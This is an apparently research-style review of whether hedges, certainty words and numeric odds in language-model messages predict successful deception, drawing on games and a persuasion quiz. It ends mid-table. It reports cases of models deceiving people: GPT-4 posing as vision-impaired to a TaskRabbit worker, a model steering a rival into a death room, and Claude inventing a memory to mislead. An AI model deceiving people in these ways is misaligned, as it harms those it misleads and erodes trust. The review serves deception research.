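# Whether hedging, certainty words and stated odds in language-model messages predict successful deception

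## What is being asked, and what counts as a successful deception

A large language model is a computer program that is trained on very large amounts of text and writes text in reply to text. The chatbots ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People now let these models advise, negotiate and play games with humans and with each other, and some of the models' messages are misleading. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, recount an early case from OpenAI's safety testing of GPT-4. The model needed a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, so it persuaded a worker on the gig platform TaskRabbit to do it by posing as a person with impaired vision.

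The question is whether hedges, certainty words or stated odds in a message predict that it will mislead the receiver. The *sender* is the language model that writes the message, and the *receiver* is the person or model that reads it and then decides. A *hedge* is a word or phrase that lowers the speaker's commitment to a claim, as in "Perhaps the north room is safe." A *certainty word* raises the commitment or the emphasis, as in "The north room is definitely safe." *Stated odds* are a probability given as a number, as in "There is a 90% chance that the north room is safe." One message can contain all three, and counting them takes word lists and some rules.

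### What makes a message deceptive

*The Definition of Lying and Deception*, James Edwin Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. An attempt to deceive therefore counts as deception only if it succeeds, so a liar whom nobody believes has lied without deceiving anyone.

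The word "intentionally" causes trouble with language models, because researchers disagree about whether models have intentions at all. Several groups have therefore adopted a functional definition, which looks at effects and leaves mental states aside. For Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions*, a system behaves deceptively when it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, write the same idea as a chain. At time *t* the sender emits a signal *Y<sub>t</sub>*, the receiver forms a belief *X<sub>t</sub>* and then takes an action *A<sub>t</sub>*. The signal is deceptive if

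1. *A<sub>t</sub>* brings the sender an actual or potential gain,
2. *A<sub>t</sub>* is a rational response for somebody who believes *X<sub>t</sub>*, and
3. *X<sub>t</sub>* is at odds with what the sender itself believes.

The third condition allows cases in which a mistaken sender persuades the receiver of something that happens to be true. These cases are rare enough to set aside here because the sender has correct information in the relevant games below.

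A study of success also needs failures to compare with, so its definition of deception must include messages that nobody falls for. Taylor and Bergen's definition does this by counting a model's output as deceptive if it contradicts a truth available to the model and would serve the model's given goal if a credulous, rational receiver acted on it. A deceptive message is therefore one that would serve the sender by creating a false belief if it worked. *Deception success* means that the receiver forms the false belief, or makes the choice, that the message was meant to produce.

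The definition excludes honest errors, even when they have the same effect on the receiver. In Mahon's example, Steffi wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so. Paul now has a false belief, but many philosophers would say that Steffi misled him without deceiving him. Language models often make such errors, for example when they cite books that do not exist. Chen, Fang and colleagues propose three observable signs that a falsehood is more than an error: it becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, it recurs in similar situations, and it measurably changes what receivers believe and do.

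Taylor and Bergen varied the order of play to test whether models misreport their moves more often when doing so is useful. In their two-player games, a model chose a move and sent a free-form message about it. In one condition, the other player chose after the message, so a false report could benefit the model. In another, the other player had already chosen, so a false report could achieve nothing. Across this and their other comparisons, the 18 models tested were generally more likely to misreport their moves when doing so was beneficial, which simple error would not explain. Taylor and Bergen measured whether a model's message matched its own move, but not whether anybody believed the message.

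Assigned roles also make it harder to decide what counts as deception. In the party game Werewolf, a few players secretly hold the role of werewolf and must keep the others from voting them out, so giving a model this role in effect instructs it to lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that a model playing such a part is deceiving anyone, any more than an actor on stage is. When they gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the part of a secret agent hiding a security breach from the President, the model wrote stage directions about its own posture and gaze between the lines of dialogue, as if writing fiction.

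This objection is strong against claims about how inclined models are to deceive, but weaker against claims about whether deception succeeds, because another player can believe a werewolf's false alibi regardless of the werewolf's internal state. However, a player's role doesn't show whether a particular message is deceptive. A werewolf who accurately recalls how everybody voted last round has sent an honest message, and a researcher who labels everything werewolves write as deceptive will be studying how werewolves talk rather than deception.

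### Cues to deception and cues to success

A *cue to deception* is a feature more common in deceptive messages than in honest ones. A *cue to success* is a feature more common in deceptive messages that work than in deceptive messages that fail. The two are easy to confuse, and the invented figures below show why that is a mistake. They describe 100 honest messages and 100 deceptive ones, 50 of which worked.

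| Share of messages that contain | Honest (100) | All deceptive (100) | Deceptive, failed (50) | Deceptive, worked (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an exclamation mark | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| the receiver's name | 30% | 30% | 20% | 40% |

Deceivers use exclamation marks twice as often as honest senders, so a monitor could use them to look for deceptive messages, but they don't predict which deceptions worked. Deceivers and honest senders use the receiver's name equally often, but it appears twice as often in deceptions that worked as in those that failed. Comparing only honest messages with deceptive ones would miss this second difference.

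Research on human lying has long recognised the second question. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, ask what accounts for liars' successes and failures. Chen, Levitan and colleagues, in *Acoustic-Prosodic and Lexical Cues to Deception and Trust*, came close to studying it directly. They played 5,340 recorded interview answers, some true and some false, to 431 raters, three per answer. The raters were right 49.93% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They distrusted answers that began after a long delay, although delay was not a reliable sign of lying in the recordings. The two delays are not quite the same measure, because the raters' clips left out the silence straight after the question. The study also compared trusted and distrusted answers with truths and lies mixed together. Identifying a cue to successful deception in the strict sense would require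 making that comparison among the lies alone.

The behaviours that accompany lying overlap with those that lead observers to suspect it. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) pooled many studies of people and found that the two sets correlated at 0.59 in one analysis and 0.72 in another. They concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong cues, and that lie detection is poor mainly because the cues are weak. This gives some reason to expect a connection between the two questions, at least among humans. But an average over dozens of behaviours does not establish that connection for any single one, and the data include no language models.

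### Four measures of success

Researchers can record the success of a deceptive message in at least four ways.

1. Changed belief. The researcher asks the receiver what is true, or how probable it is, before and after the message. This comes nearest to the definition of deception, but it depends on the receiver's own report, and the asking may itself make the receiver wary.
2. Changed choice. The researcher records what the receiver does. *Compliance* is the share of decisions in which the receiver gives the answer the sender argued for. Some receivers would have given that answer anyway, so compliance needs a comparison with receivers who got no message or a neutral one.
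3. Escaping suspicion. The researcher records whether the receiver doubts the sender aloud, accuses it or votes it out. This captures trust in the sender, which can part company with acceptance of a particular claim.
4. Winning the game. The researcher reads off the final score, which also depends on the rules, the other players and, in many games, chance.

Deception, as defined above, succeeds only when it changes a belief or a choice. Suspicion and victory are indirect measures of that success, and a game in which models talk freely shows how poor an indirect measure can be.

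### A real game: Four Bridges

Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, built a game that gives a model a reason to mislead but no instruction to do so. Four models meet in a Minecraft world with four rooms around them. Three rooms hold food and the fourth is the "death room". One player, the informed agent, gets a private message naming the death room. The other three do not know which room it is or that anyone has been told. The players talk for 35 seconds, then have another 35 in which they can both talk and vote for a room. Votes are final, and every player sees each one as it registers. A player alone in a food room scores 2 points, two who share score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. A player loses a point for entering the death room or failing to vote. The informed agent can therefore reach the top score by keeping its secret, or by warning the others and agreeing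 with them on who goes where.

Each of eight models took the informed role in 49 of the 392 standard games. Three other models labelled the messages without knowing the players' roles, the death room or the result, and fixed rules turned those labels into categories of behaviour. By this measure, the informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of games. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

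These rates use a broad definition of deception, which counts the informed agent as deceptive if it neither shares its knowledge nor uses it to help the others. In 69% of Grok 4.6's games, it stayed silent or went along with a plan that put somebody in the death room. Mahon notes an objection to definitions this broad, which is that withholding information leaves people ignorant rather than mistaken. A more basic problem for a study of wording is that a silent sender provides no words to count. Claude Opus 5 more often proposed the death room to another player. In one game it suggested one player per room, with a named rival in the death room, and wrote in its private notes that the rival's death was "not my problem". False statements about the rooms or the agent's own knowledge were the main category in only one standard game.

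Casey and colleagues logged spoken suspicion, room choice and score separately, and the three do not vary together. The informed agent ended up alone in a food room in 91% of games, and this rate differed little between honest and deceptive behaviour. At least one uninformed player entered the death room in 94% of games, and in 81% of those where the informed agent had explicitly named that room. Part of the reason is that four players who each take a different room will always put someone in the death room, whether or not anyone lies. Disbelief also contributed. Among players who received a warning from an honest informed agent, 44% of those who voiced scepticism went on to enter the death room, compared with 21% of the rest. But about half of all spoken challenges to a warning came from players who then heeded it, so voiced doubt does not reliably predict what a receiver will do.

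What receivers know beforehand also matters. In a variant of the game, Casey and colleagues told everyone that one player knew the death room, without saying which player. When the informed agent was honest, the share of games in which somebody entered the death room fell from 88% to 0.4%. More of the informed agents also named the room outright in this variant, so the players' extra knowledge may not account for the whole drop.

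### The urn game

When four players talk at once, it is hard to trace a choice to a single message. A smaller, invented game with one sender and one receiver avoids this problem. There are two urns, A and B. A ball drawn from A pays the receiver with probability 0.7, and a ball drawn from B pays with probability 0.3. The sender knows both probabilities, and the receiver knows neither. The sender wins if the receiver's ball does not pay, so it argues for B. It may do so cautiously ("I think B is perhaps the better urn"), emphatically ("B is definitely the better urn") or with a number ("B pays 70% of the time"). The receiver reads the message and chooses an urn, and then a referee draws a ball from it. To get honest messages for comparison, the referee can instead let the sender win whenever the receiver is paid, which gives the sender a reason to argue for A.

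All four measures have a clear meaning in this game. Belief has changed if the receiver comes to think B is more likely to pay than A. Compliance is the share of rounds in which the receiver picks B, and it means little unless it exceeds the share who pick B with no message, which would be about half if the urns look alike. The sender escapes suspicion if the receiver, when asked, calls the message honest. The sender wins if the ball does not pay, which depends partly on chance, because a receiver who believed the message and chose B will still be paid three times in ten.

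## How hedges, certainty words and stated odds are counted

Before researchers can test whether hedges predict deception success, they have to turn each message into numbers. For hedges and certainty words the usual number is a *density*, the number of listed words per 100 words of text:

*D* = 100 × *m* / *n*

Here *m* is the number of matches between the message and a word list, and *n* is the number of words in the message. Researchers differ over which words belong on the list and what counts as a match, and both choices can greatly change the result.

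### Scoring one message by hand

Suppose the sender in the urn game wants the receiver to pick B, the worse urn, and writes:

> I think B is almost certain to pay. I thought about A, but am not certain it pays. B definitely pays 70% of the time.

The message has 25 words, counting "70%" as one, so each match adds 4 to a density. To keep the example small, the hedge list has four entries ("I think", "perhaps", "ought" and "almost certain") and the certainty list has three ("certain", "definitely" and "completely"). Scoring uses four rules.

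1. Match whole words only. The letters of "ought" occur inside "thought", which is not a hedge.
2. Drop a match if a negation comes just before it. "Not certain" contains a certainty word but expresses doubt.
3. Where two entries overlap, keep the longer one. "Almost certain" stops short of certainty, so it counts once as a hedge, and the "certain" inside it does not count.
4. Divide by the length of the message.

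Under these rules, the message has two hedges ("I think" and "almost certain") and one certainty word ("definitely"). The table shows the scores without one or more of the rules.

| Rules applied | Hedges | Certainty words |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| No whole-word rule | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| No negation rule | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| No overlap rule | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| None of these three | 12.0 | 12.0 |
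| No division by length | 2 matches | 1 match |

The message has twice as many hedges as certainty words when all the rules are applied, but equal numbers of each without the three matching rules. Dividing the counts by message length is unnecessary for a single message, but it is needed to compare messages of different lengths. A 250-word message with two hedges and one certainty word would have the same raw counts as this one but a tenth of the densities.

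Most readers would take "am not certain it pays" as a hedge, but even the full set of rules doesn't count it, because the negation rule discards the match. Discarding negated matches is still a safer default than counting negated certainty words as hedges and negated hedges as certainty words. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) warns that "not not x" does not always mean x, and someone who is "not uncertain" about B sounds less committed than someone who is certain. The researcher can add common phrases such as "not certain" and "not sure" to the hedge list as separate entries.

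### Published lists and their rules

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) uses three lists to study the wording of human and model persuaders in a quiz. The hedge list, which comes from the linguist Ken Hyland, has more than 90 entries, from "maybe" and "in my opinion" to "postulates". The other two lists cover certainty words. One has 15 *boosters*, which mark a high degree, such as "deeply", and the other has 8 *maximizers*, which mark the top of a scale, such as "completely".

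The booster list includes "so", "right", "too", "much" and "well", and Liu and colleagues warn that these common words have many uses besides emphasis. "Pick the right urn, so you get paid as well" has three listed boosters in ten words, a density of 30 per 100 words, but none of them adds emphasis. In a quiz or an urn game, a booster count will partly measure how often people mention the right answer.

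The hedge list miscounts persuasive messages in similar ways. It includes "should", so "You should pick B" counts as hedged even though it directly recommends B. It also includes "doubt", so "no doubt" counts as a hedge unless a negation rule removes it. "Largely" is on both the hedge and booster lists. None of the three lists includes "I think" or "definitely", though Liu and colleagues give "definitely" as an example of a maximizer in their discussion.

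Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used much shorter lists, with only 12 hedges and 7 certainty words (which they call boosters), to measure how confidently models explain their verdicts on personal disputes from Reddit. Their program matches whole words, with a few wildcards so that "seem" also covers "seems" and "seemed". It ignores a hedge or certainty word if "not", "no", "n't", "never", "neither" or "nor" is among the three tokens (roughly, words) before it. It also leaves out explanations of fewer than 20 words, because a single match changes the density of hedges or certainty words too much in such a short text.

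Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose their short lists partly by reading examples. They excluded the candidate hedges "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" because none of 200 randomly chosen occurrences worked as a hedge. About two-thirds were flat assertions such as "Your reaction is reasonable." They also excluded "should" and "would", which usually express obligation or a hypothetical case. They add that such decisions may not carry over to other kinds of text. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) similarly summarizes earlier research as finding that hedge words were precise signs of uncertainty but depended heavily on the domain.

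The three-token window is imprecise. In "No doubt B definitely pays", it would cancel "definitely" because "no" appears three words earlier, although the sentence is emphatic. In "I do not think that B is definitely better", "definitely" counts because "not" is too far away. A window of separate words also can't detect a negative prefix, so "uncertain" must be listed separately as a hedge. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) treats prefixes such as "un-" as a distinct type of negation.

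Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, used regular expressions (text search patterns) to count every marker, then subtracted those that were negated or part of a longer marker, such as the "certain" in "almost certain". This should give the same totals as the hand calculation above if the patterns cover the same phrases. By contrast, the formula in *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of match together, so it can count a single keyword twice.

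The urn message counts as cautious or confident depending on which word lists are used. With the lists of Liu and colleagues, it has a hedge density of 8.0, from "almost" and "about", and no certainty words. The match on "about" is false, since "thought about A" expresses no caution, but it makes up for "I think", which the lists miss. With the lists of van Nuenen and Sachdeva, the message has no hedges and a certainty density of 4.0, from "definitely".

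A list of hedges has to suit the texts it is applied to. The rules in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, include "I think" and "I believe", which would help here. But they also include "often", and in the urn game "B often pays" is the lie. Counting that "often" as a hedge would mistake a false claim about frequency for a sign of caution.

Separate densities for hedges and certainty words are more useful than a combined score for testing which wording predicts success, because combining them loses information. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva subtract hedges from certainty words to get a single net score. That works as a summary of tone, but a message with two of each gets the same zero as a message with none. In the data of Liu and colleagues, the densities of hedges, boosters and maximizers were only very weakly correlated, with every pair below 0.2, so hedges and certainty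 words are not simply opposites in practice.

### Judgement instead of counting

A person or a language model can also read the message and judge how confident it sounds. Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, compared keyword counts with a language model's classifications on 32,625 sentences from interviews with four public figures, including the investor Ray Dalio. In the keyword counts, the correlation between Dalio's monthly use of emphatic words and his monthly use of negative words was 0.851. When the language model classified the sentences instead, the correlation was 0.206. Of 547 sentences that the keyword count had marked as highly certain, the model put 223 in a different category.

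Chen traces the errors to three weaknesses of word lists, illustrated here with the urns. Grammar can reverse a word's meaning, as in "not certain". A word can have several senses, as "right" does in "the urn on the right". And some confident sentences contain no listed word, such as "I'd bet my house on B."

The comparison is somewhat unfair to counting. Chen's program treated negated positive terms as negative, and vice versa, but Chen describes no such rule for certainty words. "Never" was itself on the emphatic list, so the program scored "never absolutely totally confident" as highly certain. Better rules would have avoided that error.

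Chen's adjustment for length may also have inflated the keyword correlation. The published formula multiplies a month's total matches by 30,000 and divides by the average length of one interview. A month with five interviews instead of one has about five times as many matches but the same average length, so every category of word scores about five times as high, and negative and emphatic words rise together whatever Dalio says. The model's figures were shares of sentences, which do not have this problem. So the fall from 0.851 to 0.206 probably overstates how much of the original correlation came from misread words, though 223 reclassified sentences out of 547 are still a lot.

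Language-model judges do well when the task is narrow. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) had a Gemini model pick out hedging phrases and checked it against their own annotation of 300 samples. Of the phrases it extracted, 97% were correct, and it missed none. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 to rate how decisive an answer sounded and compared its ratings with human labels for 100 answers. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.92. But these answers came from a model the researchers had trained to hedge with a small set of stock phrases, so free conversation is likely to be harder to judge.

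A judge can also compare messages instead of scoring each one alone. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how rewriting changes the certainty of a text, used a language model to choose the more certain sentence in pairs taken from radiology reports. A statistical model then combined these choices into one ranking, much as chess ratings rank players from the results of their games. Comparison is useful when a score such as 6 out of 10 for certainty has no clear meaning.

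Judges react to the whole message, so they may rate its wording as more confident than it is when the argument is good. Their confidence ratings will then predict success because they partly reflect the argument's quality. The problem gets worse if judges know which messages worked, so they should see only the message, not the true probabilities or the receiver's choice. Word counts avoid this problem, and anyone with the word list can reproduce them exactly. It makes sense to use both methods and to be suspicious of any result that appears with only one.

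### Three variables for stated odds

The "70%" in the urn message does not count toward either density, so stated odds need three variables of their own.

- *Presence* is whether the message gives a probability as a number.
- *Level* is how high that number is.
- *Error* is the stated probability minus the true one.

| Message | Presence | Level | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A pays 70% of the time." | yes | 0.70 | 0 |
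| "B pays 70% of the time." | yes | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| "A pays 30% of the time." | yes | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| "B is definitely the better urn." | no | none | none |

If an honest sender writes "A pays 70% of the time" and a dishonest one writes "B pays 70% of the time", the two messages have the same presence and level and differ only in error. A study that records only whether a message contains a percentage can therefore test whether numbers persuade, but not whether false numbers do. Error covers only lies stated as numbers, so it misses the last message in the table, which is false but contains no number.

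Stated odds first have to be converted to probabilities. "3 to 1 in favour" becomes 0.75, "two in three" becomes about 0.67, and "B fails only 30% of the time" becomes a 0.70 chance that B pays. Numbers that are not odds, such as the number of a round or the size of a payment, have to be excluded. A stated probability also can't simply be labelled cautious or confident. If B's true chance of paying is 30%, a sender who writes "70%" greatly overstates it but still commits to less than one who writes "B will pay".

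Ulmer and colleagues review research on how people use numbers and report that speakers often round, and that listeners take multiples of five as approximations. A figure such as 52% suggests precision, while 50% may stand for any nearby value. If an urn paid 68% of the time, saying "70%" would hardly be a lie. Researchers should therefore decide how much rounding to allow before they look at which messages succeeded.

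Calculating the error requires knowing the true probability, which the researcher sets in the urn game. A single draw would not be enough, since urn B pays out three times in ten and one payout does not make "70%" true. Outside games, the best available test is usually calibration, which measures whether events that a sender rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. This can expose a sender who habitually exaggerates, but it won't identify which messages were exaggerated.

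### Turning phrases into probabilities

Researchers can also convert a word such as "likely" to a number and then calculate an error for it. Eikema and colleagues convert such phrases using a table based on a 2022 analysis by Vogel and colleagues of how people understand them.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| impossible | 0–10% |
| almost impossible | 10–20% |
| unlikely | 20–30% |
| somewhat doubtful | 30–40% |
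| possible | 40–55% |
| likely | 55–70% |
| quite likely | 70–80% |
| very likely | 80–90% |
| certain | 90–100% |

By this table, "B is likely to pay" overstates urn B's true 30% chance by 25 to 40 percentage points. But readers vary much more than the table's ranges suggest. According to the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The sentence "It is possible that B will pay" is true, but a receiver who takes "possible" to mean 17% will underestimate B's chance of paying, and one who takes it to mean 89% will greatly overestimate it.

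The probability people attach to a phrase also depends on context. Ulmer and colleagues report that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common. They also read "possible" as more probable for a severe condition such as deafness than for an equally common but milder condition such as insomnia. A table that converts phrases into probabilities may therefore be wrong for topics other than the one it was built on.

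Researchers can rank verbal phrases by the probability they express without assigning each one an exact number. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) used a seven-step scale that runs from "exceptionally unlikely" through "about as likely as not" to "virtually certain". A researcher can use such a scale to tell whether one message claims a higher probability than another, but not to measure how many percentage points a message is from the truth, so verbal phrases and stated odds should not share one error variable. If the researcher can question the receivers, it is better to ask each of them what probability they took from the message.

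### Whether models' hedges match their own confidence

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a model's use of hedges such as "perhaps" is only weakly related to its uncertainty, even when nobody has asked it to deceive. A hedge may therefore affect the receiver without revealing much about the sender.

Researchers usually estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly and measuring the share of further answers that agree with the first. If six of ten further answers contradict the first, confidence is 0.4. Eikema and colleagues compared this figure with how decisive the first answer sounded. An answer that sounds 95% sure when confidence is 0.4 has a gap of 0.55. They averaged the gaps separately for low-confidence and high-confidence answers, so that a model could not score well just by sounding sure about easy questions. A score of 1 means that wording and confidence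 match, and 0.5 means that they are unrelated.

Three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 0.52 or 0.53, which means their hedges had almost no relation to their confidence. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the scores only to 0.55 to 0.59. Eikema and colleagues then trained the models on answers with suitable hedges worked into the sentences, which raised the scores to between 0.71 and 0.79. Models of this size can therefore learn to match their hedges to their confidence, but these three had not learned it from ordinary training.

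A model might use a hedge such as "perhaps" for a consistent level of confidence, even if that level differs from what people mean by the word. Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it, then checked whether that average held for other questions. It held fairly well within one task, with typical errors between 0.08 and 0.16, but across tasks the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The averages for different hedges were also close together, even though the models' confidence usually ranged from 0 to 1.

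For most models, the order of hedges by confidence stayed roughly the same from task to task, but much of that stability came from including sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the rank correlation for the model Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether a sentence is hedged seems to carry more information than which hedge it uses. This gives some support to density measures, which don't distinguish between hedges.

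Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave models the probabilities so that they did not have to estimate confidence. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, saw 100 sample predictions for events such as floods and had to choose a phrase from the seven-step scale. They usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same input again, but their choices did not reliably rise and fall with the probability. Giving them the summary figures, so that they had no statistics to work out, did not fix this. Most of the nine were small, so the result may apply less to the largest models. Ulmer and colleagues compared five commercial models' certainty words and hedges with whether their answers were correct, and found wide differences, from models that used them perfectly to models that used them the wrong way round.

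All of this research used tasks that called for sincere answers, and its methods don't transfer easily to deception. A sender told to recommend B will keep recommending it under repeated sampling. That consistency shows only how stable the pitch is, not which urn the model's information favours. In the urn game the sender has both probabilities, so "perhaps" cannot reflect ignorance of them. *Saying More Than They Know* criticises existing research for not separating performed hesitancy from genuine hesitancy. The distinction matters less for predicting whether deception succeeds, because the receiver sees the same word either way, but it matters a good deal for reading a hedge as a sign of the sender's doubts.

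### Checks on a measure

If people or models judge the wording, at least two of them should rate the same messages independently. The share of cases in which they agree is a poor guide on its own, because raters who give nearly every message the same label will agree most of the time by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two raters check 100 rewritten disputes for quality. One passed 99% and the other 95%, so they would agree on 94.1% by chance. They actually agreed on 94%, which gives a kappa of −0.02. In another task, two raters judged whether a model had re-checked its own conclusion. Their agreement was almost the same, at 94.9%, but kappa was 0.90. When nearly all the cases are alike,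 a low kappa means that the raters' agreement is no evidence that they can tell the cases apart, though it does not prove that they were careless.

For word lists, the equivalent precaution is to delete one entry at a time and recalculate the result. In the Werewolf games that Cui and colleagues studied, deleting one keyword cut the werewolves' apparent excess of emotional emphasis from +0.139 to +0.002. In the booster list above, "right" and "so" would be the first words to delete. If deleting one common word removes a correlation with deception success, the correlation depends on that word, and the researcher should read the messages that contain it.

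Message length still affects hedge density after dividing by word count. One hedge gives a density of 20 per 100 words in a 5-word message but only 2 in a 50-word message, so the most extreme scores tend to come from the shortest messages. A 20-word minimum removes many of these, but it can also remove one side of a comparison, such as the human persuaders in the quiz chats, who averaged 14 words while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 70.

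When a sender writes several messages before the receiver decides, the hedge density depends on how the messages are combined. Suppose one message has one hedge in 5 words and the next has one in 95. Averaging the two densities gives about 10.5 hedges per 100 words, while pooling the text gives 2. Pooling is usually better because it gives every word the same weight. Longer messages also have room for more arguments, which may persuade people regardless of the wording, so an analysis of deception success should include word count as a separate predictor alongside the densities.

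## The case that confident wording helps deception succeed

A receiver in the urn game cannot see how often either urn pays and has only the sender's message to go on, including how confident it sounds. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, use the term *confidence heuristic* for people's tendency to assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. If receivers think this way, a sender who wants them to choose the worse urn, B, gains with no extra effort by writing "B is definitely the better urn" instead of "I think B is perhaps the better urn".

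Price and Stone ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers, who each judged how likely several stocks were to rise. In all three, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser to the reasonably well calibrated one. The advisers' confidence also affected how knowledgeable they seemed and, in the third experiment, how many of their judgments the students thought were correct. Neither adviser was trying to mislead anyone, and because both expressed confidence as likelihoods, the evidence is more relevant to stated odds than to words such as "definitely".

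Relying on confidence makes sense if confident claims are usually true. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports the accuracy of a question-answering system at different levels of expressed certainty. When the system ran on the model Qwen, answers with phrases such as "I am confident" or "certainly" were right 79.9% of the time, compared with 41.7% for "I believe" or "likely" and 28.3% for "not sure" or "possibly". The order was the same with the model Llama. Someone who had used this system for a while would reasonably trust "certainly" over "possibly", and a dishonest sender could exploit that trust.

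The absence of a hedge is much weaker evidence. Qwen used none of these phrases in 67% of its answers, and 58.7% of those answers were right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of errors by language models, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged ones 40.2%. But as a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, hedging scored only 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A receiver who treats unhedged wording as a sign of knowledge will therefore accept many honest mistakes, and has little protection against a lie worded the same way.

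Sounding completely sure could instead make a sender less convincing to the receivers who think hardest about the message. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, although this difference disappears when the situation itself offers a lot of certainty.

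### The quiz experiment

The main evidence linking confident wording to deception by a language model comes from the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, whose word lists appear above. They recruited 1,242 people in the United States and randomly assigned 888 to take the quiz and 354 to act as persuaders. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

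Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers, drawn from three sets:

- Trivia questions were statements to mark true or false, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia."
- "Illusion" questions set the right answer against an invented one. One asked whether the Incan or the "Shiamesh" civilization lacked a written language.
- Forecasting questions asked about events two weeks away, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher than today.

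For each question, the persuader saw a random tag with an instruction to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers never saw the tags. They knew their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful". They had to wait two minutes before answering, which left time for a short conversation, and had three minutes at most.

Everyone earned £5, and the most accurate quiz takers and most persuasive human persuaders earned a £10 bonus. The bonus gave both sides a reason to try, which matters because a model can easily look persuasive next to people with nothing to gain. Claude's instructions described the exercise as a role-play the partner had consented to, allowed it to lie, and told it to always pretend it was arguing for the right answer.

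The measure of success was compliance.

| Persuader argued for | Claude | Human | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| the right answer | 88.61% | 85.13% | 3.48 |
| the wrong answer | 45.67% | 35.36% | 10.31 |
| either (all questions) | 67.52% | 59.91% | 7.61 |

Claude was more persuasive whether it argued for the right or the wrong answer, and its lead was larger when it argued for the wrong one (95% confidence interval: 5.87 to 14.76 points). Persuasion accounts for only part of the 45.67%, since people who took the quiz alone got about 30% of their answers wrong.

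Forecasting questions fit the definition of deception badly because nobody knew the answers at the time. The persuader saw only the trend over the previous two weeks, and Liu and colleagues scored compliance against that trend, so a persuader tagged "deceptive" might have argued for something that came true. In the remaining questions, the persuader knew the right answer and argued against it, and Claude's lead is slightly larger on these, at 39.99% against 28.23%. Claude also kept its lead when 12 questions were removed that more than 90% of the solo group had answered correctly.

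Claude misled people more often than paid humans did. Its wording may be one reason, but its messages were also about five times as long as the humans' and used longer sentences and harder words. In one published chat, Claude had to convince a quiz taker that Darwin did not sail on the Beagle. It replied that the ship was HMS Endeavour, that people mix it up "because darwin wrote about beagles in his research", and that it remembered studying this in a history of science class. The message sounds sure throughout and includes an invented memory, but by the published word lists it contains one hedge ("about") and no certainty words.

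### Which words went with compliance

Liu and colleagues used a *mediation model* to estimate how much of Claude's advantage ran through particular kinds of words. The model has two steps. The first measures how much more often Claude used a kind of word than the human persuaders did; call this difference *a*. The second measures how compliance changes with the density of those words when the type of persuader is held constant; call this *b*. The product *a* × *b* is the *indirect effect*, the part of Claude's advantage that the model attributes to those words. Whatever remains is the *direct effect*, *c′*:

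total effect = *a* × *b* + *c′*

For instance, Claude used 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words than the human persuaders, and each extra maximizer per 100 words was associated with 10.40 more points of compliance. Multiplying these gives about 1.5 points. The table lists the published estimates for all three kinds of word, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Kind of word | Claude minus humans, per 100 words (*a*) | Points of compliance per extra word per 100 (*b*) | Indirect effect in points |
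|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizers ("completely") | +0.15 | +10.40 | +1.53 (0.77 to 2.77) |
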